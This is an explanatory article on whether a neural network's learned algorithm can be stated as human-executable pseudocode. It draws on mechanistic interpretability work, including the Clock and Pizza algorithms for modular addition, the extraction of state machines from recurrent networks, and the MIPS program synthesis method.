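# Whether a neural network's learned algorithm can be stated as human-executable pseudocode

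## What does it mean to state a network's algorithm as pseudocode?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers that no programmer chose. Training usually starts with random numbers and adjusts them over many examples until the program produces good enough outputs, such as the right label for a photograph or a plausible next word for a sentence. The resulting numbers encode a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, called the learned algorithm. It often works very well, but nobody has written down its steps, and the network's own developers cannot read it the way they read ordinary code.

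Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover a network's algorithm. According to OpenAI's *understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, it "seeks to completely reverse engineer a model's computations". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, says the end product might be "as explicit as pseudocode". Pseudocode is a procedure written as ordered steps for a human reader, without the full syntax of a programming language. *Simple pseudocode for transformer decoding a la GPT*, a blog post, places it halfway between mathematical notation and code that runs. Whether a network's algorithm can take that form depends a good deal on what one is asking for. Under one reading, every network's algorithm can, but that answer is almost useless.

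### Neurons, layers and transformers

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common one is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

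Here is a complete network with two inputs, x and y, and six hand-picked weights:

```
h1 = ReLU(1·x − 1·y)
h2 = ReLU(0·x + 1·y)
output = 1·h1 + 1·h2
```

For x = 7 and y = 4, the first neuron gives 3, the second gives 4, and the output is 7. For x = 2 and y = 9, the first neuron turns the difference of −7 into 0, the second gives 9, and the output is 9. On numbers like these the network returns the larger input, though none of the three lines contains an explicit comparison. The forward pass is this fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps.

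One way to check what a part of the network contributes is to ablate it, which means replacing its activity with a constant, or with its activity on another input, and seeing whether the output changes. If h1 is fixed at zero, the inputs 7 and 4 give 4 instead of 7, while 2 and 9 still give 9. So the first neuron matters only when x is the larger number, and it supplies the excess of x over y.

A recurrent network applies the same weights once for each item in a sequence and carries the result of each step into the next. If we feed the output above back in as y, starting from zero, the same six weights compute a running maximum. The list 3, 8, 5 produces 3, 8 and 8.

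Large language models mostly use a different design, the transformer, which works on tokens (words or pieces of words). It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds another vector for the token's position. Attention then moves information between positions. The position being updated gets a query vector, and every position it may draw on gets a key vector and a value vector. The product of the query and a key is a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and attention outputs the average of the values weighted by those shares. For example, two positions with scores of 2 and 0 get shares of about 0.88 and 0.12. In models of the GPT family, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A unit that performs this computation is called an attention head, and a layer runs several side by side.

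The MLP (multilayer perceptron) follows attention. It is a small network of neurons that processes each position separately. Attention and the MLP each add their results to the residual stream, a running sum kept for every position that later layers take as input. A last matrix turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

### Two algorithms and three levels

The word "algorithm" can refer to a network's training procedure or to its forward pass. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives separate pseudocode for each. The training pseudocode runs the forward pass on a text, measures how little probability the network gave to the tokens that came next, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce this error, and repeats. It returns a set of parameters. The forward-pass pseudocode takes those parameters as given and uses them to turn a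 text into predictions.

The code that trains and runs a network is different from the algorithm the network learns, though the two are easy to confuse. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a 200-line file of plain Python that trains a small GPT and generates text with it. Its opening comment, which *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) quotes, reads: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." The comment is fair as a claim about training and running a GPT. But the file is the same whether the network trains on names or on recipes, so it doesn't contain the regularities the network learns from either.

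In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying any information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the representations and steps it uses to solve that problem, and the physical realisation of those steps (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*). One of his examples was a cash register. Its goal is addition, and its procedure might be to add decimal digits from the right and carry. The hardware might be gears or transistors, but a child could carry out the same procedure with a pencil instead.

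The six-weight network also has all three levels. Its goal is to find the larger of two numbers, its procedure is to take the second number and add the amount, if any, by which the first exceeds it, and its weights serve as its hardware. For a language model, the top level is fairly clear because people write down the training objective. The middle level is harder to identify. Ku and colleagues point out that no one defines a language model's representations and algorithms in advance, as programmers did for older rule-based systems, and that what training produces has no obvious location in the network.

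Earlier attempts to apply Marr's scheme to machine learning often treated the training procedure as the algorithmic level. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) give the example of a game-playing network for which the "algorithm" was the learning rule and the "implementation" was the choice of architecture and software settings. They consider this useful for thinking about training but irrelevant to the trained network. They argue that unless someone has first interpreted the network's internals, applying the scheme to the network itself yields only the trivial description that the vectors are the representations and the forward pass is the algorithm.

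Researchers have disagreed about whether networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, all learn the same thing. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) traces much of the confusion to comparisons that mixed Marr's levels. It argues that the networks share one "abstract algorithm", though their circuits differ in detail. Yet it places that algorithm at the computational level, the level of the goal, which suggests that the border between a goal and a very general procedure is not sharp.

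### The forward pass as pseudocode

The trivial answer deserves a proper look, because it is a real answer. In 2022 Phuong and Hutter could find no published pseudocode for any transformer, so they wrote some. They stripped out routine code, used single letters for variables and replaced loops with sums. A GPT, with training and text generation included, came to fewer than 50 lines, where one self-contained program in the language C took about 2,000. Much abbreviated, the forward pass is:

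```
X ← token vectors + position vectors
for each layer:
    X ← X + attention(normalise(X))
    X ← X + MLP(normalise(X))
return softmax(output matrix · normalise(X))
```

The two lines that begin "X ← X +" update the residual stream. "Normalise" rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. The MLP in GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019, uses the GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU. Every step in the listing is precise, so a patient person who knew the parameters could follow it and get the same output as the computer, apart from rounding differences.

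Running the smallest GPT-2 by hand would take roughly 250 million operations per token. The model has 124 million parameters, according to the model page for Microsoft's *gpt2*. (Older texts give 117 million, a counting error that OpenAI acknowledges in notes copied on DagsHub.) Each parameter requires about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) both give this rule of thumb.

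That makes roughly 250 million operations. A more careful count gives a similar total. The layers of GPT-2 small hold about 85 million parameters, which require 170 million operations. The output matrix compares a vector of 768 numbers with each of 50,257 vocabulary entries, which takes another 77 million. Attention over a long text adds as many as 19 million.

At ten seconds per operation, a person working without sleep would need nearly 80 years to do 250 million operations. This estimate is generous, since ten seconds is quick for multiplying two numbers with several decimal places. It also covers only one token. Every earlier token in the prompt must also pass through the layers, so a ten-token prompt would take more than five centuries.

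Another problem, besides time, is that the fifty lines fit every network of this design equally well. According to Phuong and Hutter, GPT-3 uses the same listing with larger sizes and one changed attention step. Everything that separates a network trained on English from one trained on chess games is in the parameters, which the listing treats as an input. Stating this particular network's algorithm this way therefore requires attaching its 124 million parameters to the listing.

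### Asking for a shorter description

Researchers who say they want a network's algorithm usually want more than a record of its computations. According to the blog Made of Bugs, anyone can trace a model's execution step by step and look at every number, but the goal is to extract "higher-level human-comprehensible algorithms" that help people predict what the model will do.

Daniel Filan, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, had already made such a request in a June 2018 blog post, which CHAI announced in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018). He wanted tools that take a trained network and output "something like pseudocode", which developers could read and understand without running the system. He called this goal mechanistic transparency.

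The steps could be large, such as "sort" or "detect cats", provided that each could be broken down into smaller pseudocode. Ideally, this would continue until the pieces of the network were small enough for a person with pen and paper to understand what they do within an hour. Filan added two conditions. Substituting all the steps back in, down to the smallest pieces, must give the original network or something so close that the differences do not matter, and the steps must be meaningful. Splitting a 256-layer image classifier into "the first 128 layers" and "the last 128 layers" is accurate but explains nothing, whereas identifying edge detectors that feed a detector for floppy ears would be progress.

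An early commenter on the post doubted that this could work for very capable systems. Because training optimises for performance and not readability, the pseudocode might have so many modules and interactions that no team could understand it. Filan hoped to find some simple quantity that training could also optimise and that would make networks easier to read, but neither side had much evidence in 2018.

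Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a series from David Bau's research group at Northeastern University, makes the same request at a scale where one can check the answers. Each puzzle is a small network trained on a toy task. Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), the April puzzle, supplied two attention-only transformers that pick the largest number in a list with 100% accuracy, and asked solvers to "reverse-engineer the algorithm each model has learned". The easier one has a single layer and reads single digits. The harder one has two layers and reads numbers up to 99 as separate tens and ones, so it must somehow combine the digits first. The puzzle stated the goal, so solvers only had to find the algorithm, which is Marr's middle level.

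The May puzzle shows how far the middle level can stray from what a person would do. Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026) asked about a two-layer network with 9,600 parameters that reads ten symbols, drawn from the letters a to j, and reports how many different ones occur. A person would go through the string and tick off new letters. *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, one solver's write-up, finds nothing so uniform. It divides the alphabet into four groups, each with its own mechanism:

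```
count ← 0
if b occurs, add 1
if f occurs, add 1
add the number of letters among a, d, g, h that occur
add the number of letters among c, e, i, j that occur
```

The last two lines look alike, but the network computes them differently. For a, d, g and h, each of the four heads in the first layer attends to one letter and copies a marker of it into later positions, so a late position records which of the four have appeared. A head in the second layer reads that record. For c, e, i and j, the first layer writes into the position where the answer will appear. At that position, each letter weakens the influence of a start-of-sequence marker that favours low counts, which raises the answer by about one per letter.

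The best support for the four-way split is an ablation in which the solver replaced the output of one second-layer head at a time with its average. When the input contained letters from that head's group, accuracy fell to 0% and the reported count dropped by about the number of those letters. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the input contained none of them. This is good evidence of which head handles which letters, but weaker evidence of how each head handles them, which the write-up supports with other measurements.

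The five lines also omit that one group works by addition and another by cancellation. Whether they should include this depends on what the reader wants to know. They are, however, much easier to carry out by hand than the forward pass. A person can follow them in a few seconds, while running even this tiny network by hand on one string would take around 200,000 operations, at two per parameter, or more than three weeks without a break.

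Stating a network's algorithm as pseudocode involves three properties, and a description can have some without the others. It is executable if a person could carry out its steps with pencil and paper in a reasonable time. It is understandable if a reader can see why the steps produce the answer. It is true of the network if the network itself goes through those steps, rather than producing the same outputs in a different way.

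The forward pass of GPT-2 is true of GPT-2 and fails on the other two counts. A description in Filan's style, with "detect cats" as one of its steps, might be both true and understandable while remaining far too long to work through by hand once someone has expanded every step. (Researchers disagree about whether a person has to be able to carry out the steps at all, and about how long a program can get before "algorithm" stops being the right word for it.)

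Truth is the property readers are most likely to assume without checking. "Return the larger number" is a rule anyone can follow and understand, and it matched the six-weight network on both pairs of inputs above. But when x = 3 and y = −2, the network returns 5 instead of 3.

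## How is an algorithm read off the weights by hand?

A single pair of inputs can expose a wrong rule, as x = 3 and y = −2 did for "return the larger number", but comparing outputs can't show how a network does modular addition. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and wrap around at p. For p = 113 there are only 12,769 possible pairs, and a well-trained network gets practically all of them right. The schoolbook rule, which is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total reaches 113, also gets them right, so finding out whether the network follows that rule requires looking at the weights.

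Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, read an algorithm off the weights of a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and roughly 225,000 parameters. On their reading, the network turns each number into an angle, combines the two angles with trigonometric formulas, and scores every possible answer by how well it fits the result. This is nothing like the schoolbook rule. It is the most studied case of reading an algorithm off weights by hand, and researchers are still correcting the explanation.

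### Adding with angles

For p = 5, the numbers 0 to 4 are spaced evenly around a circle, 72° apart, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the angle of 2. This gives 3 + 4 = 2, which is correct when numbers wrap around at 5.

The network doesn't store angles as such. It stores the coordinates of each point on the circle, which are the cosine and sine of its angle, and it needs the coordinates of the summed angle. Trigonometry supplies them:

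```
for each frequency k in use:
    w ← 360° · k / p
    C ← cos(w·a)·cos(w·b) − sin(w·a)·sin(w·b)
    S ← sin(w·a)·cos(w·b) + cos(w·a)·sin(w·b)
    for each candidate c from 0 to p − 1:
        add C·cos(w·c) + S·sin(w·c) to the score of c
answer ← the candidate with the highest score
```

The frequency k is the number of times the inputs go around the circle as they run from 0 to p. With k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4, the coordinates are (−0.809, −0.588) for 3 and (0.309, −0.951) for 4. The third line gives C = −0.250 − 0.559 = −0.809, and the fourth gives S = −0.182 + 0.769, or about 0.588. These are the coordinates of the point at 144°. The candidates 0 to 4 then score −0.81, 0.31, 1.00, 0.31 and −0.81, so the output is 2.

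Another trigonometric identity reduces the score of each candidate c to cos(w(a + b − c)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer and drops as c moves away from it around the circle.

One frequency is enough for p = 5, but for p = 113 neighbouring points on the circle are only about 3.2° apart. The cosine of 3.2° is 0.998, so the closest wrong answers score 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. A softmax can't separate scores this close unless the network multiplies them by a very large number. Choosing a different frequency doesn't help, because 113 is prime and so every frequency uses the same 113 points. It only changes which wrong answers lie next to the right one. At frequency 14, for example, the nearest wrong answers are off by 8.

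Adding the scores from several frequencies helps because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency can score low at another. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two scores nearly cancel. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores about 2.6.

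### The evidence in the weights

The first clue was that almost everything inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. Nanda and colleagues measured these waves with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves and calculates how much of each frequency the list contains. With 113 inputs there are 56 possible frequencies, and random numbers would contain some of each. The table of input vectors contained substantial amounts of only six, and later parts of the network used five of those.

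At the output end of the network, multiplying the last two weight matrices together gives a direct map from the 512 neurons to the 113 scores. This map consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine wave for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder of under 0.55%. The neurons' input to the cosine pattern for frequency 14 was well approximated by 44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb). This nearly matches the formula for C, which has two equal coefficients with a minus sign between them. Across the ten patterns, the trigonometric formulas accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation.

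The ablations are stronger evidence than the waves, which could be a by-product of some other procedure. Their effect was measured by the loss, which is high when the network gives little probability to the right answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Keeping only the part of the neurons' output that lies outside the ten patterns made the loss worse than that of random guessing. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas fitted to them, each using a single frequency, raised the loss by 3% and didn't change accuracy.

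Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, gave similar results with three or four frequencies each. The frequencies differed between networks, so the same pseudocode applies to each, but its constants have to be read off each network's weights separately.

The description also helped to explain grokking, a delay between memorising the training data and performing well on unseen data. The network saw only 30% of the pairs and had memorised them after about 1,400 passes, but it did poorly on unseen pairs until around the 10,000th pass and then improved abruptly. Nanda and colleagues tracked the loss using only the five frequencies and found that it began to fall well before this improvement. The trigonometric circuit had been growing all along, and the abrupt improvement came as weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. *Understanding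 AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, calls grokking the setting in which this kind of measurement "has been demonstrated most completely".

This evidence covers what enters the MLP and what comes out, but not how the network computes the products in the lines for C and S. A layer of ReLU neurons can only add, scale and clip. Two of the four attention heads appear to do some of the multiplying, since attention multiplies values by shares and both depend on the inputs. The other two mostly amplify the signal. Nanda and colleagues didn't explain how the neurons do the rest of the multiplying.

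### The Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed attention's ability to multiply by fixing it to give both inputs the same weight. The network could then only average the two points on the circle before the MLP, but it could still learn to add modulo 59. They called this network's procedure the Pizza and Nanda and colleagues' earlier one the Clock.

Doubling the angle of the average gives the angle of the sum. For p = 5, the points for 3 and 4 lie at 216° and 288°, so their midpoint is in the direction of 252°, which doubles to 504°, the sum of the two angles. Sometimes the midpoint lies in the opposite direction from half the sum of the angles. For 0 and 3, for example, it lies at 288° instead of 108°. Doubling still works because both directions double to 216°, the position of 3. Each answer therefore corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc,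 and the network has to compute which pair contains the midpoint.

Zhong and colleagues give a version that a person can carry out. It replaces the lines for C and S with these:

```
x ← (cos(w·a) + cos(w·b)) / 2
y ← (sin(w·a) + sin(w·b)) / 2
C ← |x| − |y|
S ← |x + y|/√2 − |x − y|/√2
```

This method uses absolute values, each of which a pair of ReLU neurons can easily compute, instead of products of the inputs. It works because |cos t| − |sin t| stays close to cos 2t. For inputs 3 and 4 with p = 5, candidate 2 scores 0.63 and the runner-up scores 0.21. The networks themselves use a more elaborate approximation of the same kind.

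In its exact form, the Pizza gives candidate c the score

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the inputs are. The Pizza therefore works poorly when two inputs lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre and every candidate scores close to zero. Using several frequencies compensates for this, since inputs that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another.

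The extra factor also makes it possible to test which algorithm a network uses. The right answer's score should depend on the distance between the inputs in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. Zhong and colleagues grouped input pairs by their difference and measured how much the right answer's score varied within each group, relative to its overall variation. This ratio was 0.17 for a network with fixed attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention.

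A second test measures how similarly the scores respond to a small change in each input's vector. The responses should match if the network uses only the average of the two vectors. The similarity was 99% with fixed attention and 33% with ordinary attention. The researchers then stripped the fixed-attention network down to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the stripped-down network's scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%.

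Networks that blended fixed and ordinary attention moved from one pattern to the other as the share of ordinary attention grew, and some seemed to mix the two patterns. But only 34% of the successful one-layer networks arranged their inputs in circles, so neither algorithm covers most of the networks trained. The other 66% used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

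### How the neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues tried every input and confirmed that the MLP doubles the angle, but this did not show how it does so. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how for networks with fixed attention.

Each neuron responds to the inputs in a wave, and its effect on the candidates is a wave as well. Both waves have a phase, meaning how far they are shifted along the circle. Yip and colleagues noticed that the phase on the output side was almost exactly twice the phase on the input side, and that the phases of different neurons were spread fairly evenly around the circle. Evenly spread samples of a curve are what one uses to estimate the area under it with thin rectangles. On their account the MLP does just this, with one rectangle per neuron, and the area is

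∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a + b − c)),

where the phase φ runs over a full turn. The left side contains only half the angle of the sum, which is what the midpoint provides, and the right side contains the whole angle. The Pizza's distance factor multiplies both sides and doesn't affect the argument.

In the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the true area by 3% to 5%. They also wanted to guarantee a limit on the error without running every input, and from the weights alone they could prove an upper bound of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. That guarantee is weak, though any bound under 100% shows that the explanation captures some of what the weights do. The bound is much larger than the measured error because errors from neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and they had no computationally efficient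 way to account for that.

The explanation fits some networks better than others. In 100 of the 151 trained networks, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides, except for neurons dominated by a constant. In 78 of those 100, the doubling of phases held well for all frequencies.

Identifying a network's algorithm by its outputs can give the wrong answer. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the main network's final scores and the Pizza formula only 86%, even though the network averages its inputs as the Pizza requires. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. This wave strengthens the right answer when the inputs lie opposite each other, which is where the Pizza is weak, and so it hides the dependence on distance that would identify the Pizza.

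He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a related account in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|. If the phases are evenly spread, the x halves should cancel across neurons, leaving only the |x| halves. They trained a two-layer ReLU network for p = 23, then replaced the ReLU without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x² but fell to about 4%, which is chance level, with x or x³.

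They also worked out the sum of all the waves in an idealised network that uses every frequency and x² instead of ReLU. The sum has a peak at the right answer and two false peaks, half as high, at twice each input. For inputs 3 and 4, the correct peak is at 7 and the false ones are at 6 and 8. The softmax then removes the false peaks if training has made the scores large enough.

The algorithm can also be written into the weights by hand. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if someone writes cosine waves with random phases into a ReLU network, and gives each neuron an output phase equal to the sum of its two input phases, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a neuron of the expected form in a network trained on a compositional arithmetic task, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to networks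 that only add.

### One algorithm or several?

By 2024, two algorithms had been named for the same small task, and an unknown number of others had not. Two papers from 2025 argue that the differences between these algorithms are mostly superficial. Real differences between networks this simple would suggest that larger ones will be hard to describe.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes an abstract algorithm that is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. Suppose an unknown number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

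A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but each frequency still narrows down the possible answers. Frequency 14 gives nearly the same score to answers that differ by 8, and frequency 35 does the same for answers that differ by 42. Only the right answer scores high at every frequency. The paper proves that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus p, and trained networks follow this trend. When the modulus was 66, which does have smaller factors, they tended to use frequencies that give exact remainder classes.

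The proposal seems to cover both the Clock and the Pizza, but "Keep the candidates that every frequency favours" doesn't explain how a network identifies those candidates before it has computed the sum. The Clock does it with products and the Pizza with averages. The paper compares them to two programs that use the same search method but store their data differently. That comparison is reasonable, but it means that the abstract algorithm leaves out the step that took the most work to explain. The algorithm also doesn't explain why a one-layer MLP learns every available frequency when its inputs arrive as bare labels and only a handful when it can learn its own input vectors.

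In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published and examined the signals entering the MLP at a single frequency. If the Clock were right, these signals should form a circle. In both networks they filled a disc, as they would if the network had added the two points. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same resemblance, and the tests devised to distinguish the two algorithms didn't always do so.

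This is good evidence against a pure Clock, though "the same algorithm" slightly overstates the similarity. The differences between the two kinds of network were small but statistically significant on the new measures, and large on the older test of symmetry. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention carry the product terms that the Clock requires. Attention seems to do some of the multiplying, and the MLP does most of the rest.

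It doesn't refute the 2023 ablations either, because they tested the angles that enter the network and the waves that leave the MLP, which both algorithms share. They couldn't establish how the network gets from the angles to the waves. The final scores are little evidence of this, since the Clock formula fits a Pizza network almost perfectly.

Papers from 2026 haven't settled whether networks learn several algorithms or variants of one. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, credits Zhong and colleagues with showing that several algorithms exist, but also reports that the Chinese Remainder account unifies them. Nguyen studies modular multiplication, where earlier researchers had found all frequencies in use and no clear pattern. The pattern appears once one writes each number as a power of a fixed base and relabels it by its exponent. Modulo 5, for instance, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so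 multiplying them means adding the exponents (which wrap around at 4) to get 2¹, or 2. The network was doing addition, but a Fourier transform on the ordinary labels had hidden this. A hand reading can therefore fail because the researcher picked the wrong coordinates.

### What a person can carry out, and what it cost

A person with a table of sines and cosines can run the Clock algorithm for p = 113 and five frequencies in about 2,200 multiplications and additions, which takes about six hours at ten seconds each. The network's forward pass needs more than 400,000 operations, counting two per parameter, and would take about seven weeks at the same rate. Adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more takes a few seconds.

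The six hours of work produce a cleaned-up version of the network. A person who follows the Clock or the Pizza gets the scores that the formulas predict, without the extra ripples in the network's own scores. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the Clock formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores and gave a lower loss than the network itself. Recovering the remaining 5% requires going back to the 512 neurons. The integral can't recover it, because it replaces the sum over neurons with the value that the sum approximates.

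Still, a reader who remembers some trigonometry can see why each step works, which is much harder to see from the forward pass. It is doubtful whether the lines for C and S fully describe the computation a given network performs, and for networks with ordinary attention they probably describe only part of it.

Getting this far took a lot of skilled work. Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis "required significant amounts of manual effort". Of the five, Tom Lieberum found the surprising periodicity, and Neel Nanda worked out the algorithm from the weights. Almost two years later, a team of four that included Lawrence Chan, from the original five, explained the MLP step for a simplified network. Both teams knew from the start what the network was computing, which is rarely true of the behaviours people most want to explain. Training takes little effort compared with this analysis,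 and each of the 151 networks in the study by Yip and colleagues took about 12 minutes to train on a single graphics card.

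## How are networks turned into state machines and Python code?

Reading an algorithm off the weights by hand is slow, so researchers have long wanted programs that explain networks automatically. In the 1990s they called this work rule extraction, and many of their methods wrote if-then rules for each neuron. Craven (1996) pointed out in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that these rule sets tended to grow with the network, even when the larger network had learned nothing more complicated.

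Craven's own program, Trepan, fits a decision tree to the outputs of a network without using the network's weights. A decision tree is a flowchart of tests on the input that ends in an answer. Trepan first replaces the label of every training example with the network's output. It then picks a test that separates examples with different labels, splits the examples into branches, and repeats this on each branch. Few training examples reach the lower branches, so Trepan generates new inputs that would reach them and runs the network on those too. In the main experiments, it had at least 10,000 examples before choosing each test.

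The experiments covered six classification tasks, such as finding genes in bacterial DNA and predicting the party of US representatives from their votes. The trees had 9 to 26 tests on average and gave the same answer as the networks on 89% to 97% of unseen examples. This share is the match accuracy, which Craven called fidelity. Trees of this size are fairly easy to follow, although a single test could be "at least three of these five conditions hold". But Trepan used only the networks' inputs and answers, so its trees are no evidence that the networks go through the same steps.

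### From hidden states to a state machine

Recurrent networks are easier to describe as a series of steps, because all they carry from one input to the next is a list of numbers called the hidden state. If the hidden state takes only a limited number of meaningfully different values, the network behaves like a finite-state machine. Such a machine has a fixed set of states, one of which is the starting state. A table gives the next state for every combination of current state and input symbol, and each state has an output. This machine reads a string of bits and outputs 1 if it has seen an odd number of 1s:

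| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| even (start) | even | odd | 0 |
| odd | odd | even | 1 |

Suppose a recurrent network's hidden state is a single number, s, which starts at zero. For each bit x, the network replaces s with 0.9·|s − x| and reports "odd" whenever s is above 0.5. The inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 take s through 0.90, 0.81, 0.17 and 0.75. These values fall into a high group and a low group, and the starting value belongs to the low group. To extract a machine, one treats each group as a state and records where each symbol leads. A 1 moves s to the other group and a 0 keeps it in the same group, which gives the table above.

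The network is right about every string of up to six bits. However, each 0 shrinks s by a tenth, so a 1 followed by six 0s leaves it at 0.48, and the network wrongly outputs "even". The extracted table is right for strings of any length, which makes it a better program than the network but not an exact description of it.

Training can produce networks without this flaw. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks on the parity of short strings and found that the networks could remain accurate on strings of 10,000 bits. They also extracted a machine at each stage of training from a network with 100 hidden neurons, which was trained on every string of up to ten bits. At first the machine grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every string, which amounts to a lookup table that stores each answer instead of computing it. Once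 the network fitted its training data, states began to merge, and when enough states had merged to make the machine finite, accuracy on long strings jumped.

Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the merging to the way training reduces error. If two strings should always lead to the same outputs and their hidden states are close together, moving one state towards the other is often the quickest way to reduce the error. Not all such pairs get close enough to merge, so the final machine had far more than two states. A standard procedure that combines states with identical future outputs then reduced it to the two-state table. The table therefore describes the network's behaviour correctly but leaves out distinctions the network still makes internally.

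### State explosion

The boundaries between groups are less obvious when the hidden state is larger. In 1996 Omlin and Giles divided the range of each hidden neuron into q equal intervals, so that s neurons give q^s cells, each a possible state. Cutting each range in half gives 256 cells for eight neurons, but more than a quadrillion for 50. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried the method on networks with at least 50 hidden neurons. After 1,000 seconds it hadn't produced a complete machine for any of them, and the incomplete machines often had over 60,000 states.

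This growth is known as state explosion. Some of it comes from the grid, which can split one meaningful state into thousands of cells. The rest is unavoidable in a machine that lists its states one by one. Storing k independent bits takes 2^k states, and storing the last five digits of a number takes 100,000.

State explosion harms understanding more than execution. A person could still run a machine with 60,000 states, since each input symbol requires only one lookup. But at 50 rows a page, its transition table would fill 1,200 pages, with no explanation of what any state represents.

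Weiss and colleagues avoided the grid by starting with a single group of hidden states and splitting it only when necessary. They used L\*, a 1987 algorithm that learns a state machine by asking a teacher whether given strings belong to the language and whether a proposed machine is correct. Running the network on a string answers the first question. To answer the second, they compared the proposed machine with the current grouping of the network's hidden states. When the two classified a string differently, they ran the network on it to see which was wrong. If the proposed machine was wrong, they gave L\* the string as a counterexample, and if the grouping was wrong, they split a group.

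The extraction method was tested on networks trained to recognise nine random languages, each definable by a ten-state machine. Eight of the nine extracted machines had 10 or 11 states, and the ninth had 155. On strings of 1,000 symbols, the extracted machines agreed with the networks about 99.9% of the time. Extraction took at most 30 seconds.

The method did much worse on a network that had learned to recognise simple email addresses. This network had made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, yet the extraction soon revealed that it wrongly accepted "25.net". After three minutes the proposed machine had 134 states and was barely better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspected that no small machine could represent what this network had learned. The attempt was still useful because it exposed errors that had not shown up on the test set.

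Balanced parentheses were difficult for another reason. Each counterexample extended the machine by only one level of nesting, and it had reached a depth of eight when time ran out. No finite-state machine can handle unlimited nesting, but a short program can do so by counting unclosed parentheses. Replacing a list of states with a few variables can therefore make a description much shorter.

### MIPS

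Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this replacement in *Opening the AI black box*. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), trains a recurrent network on a task and turns it into a Python program without anyone inspecting the network.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly on test data. A network that needs to store two numbers might store their sum and difference instead, because later weights can undo the mixing. MIPS therefore rewrites the hidden state in simpler coordinates, chosen so that the stored numbers affect one another as little as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

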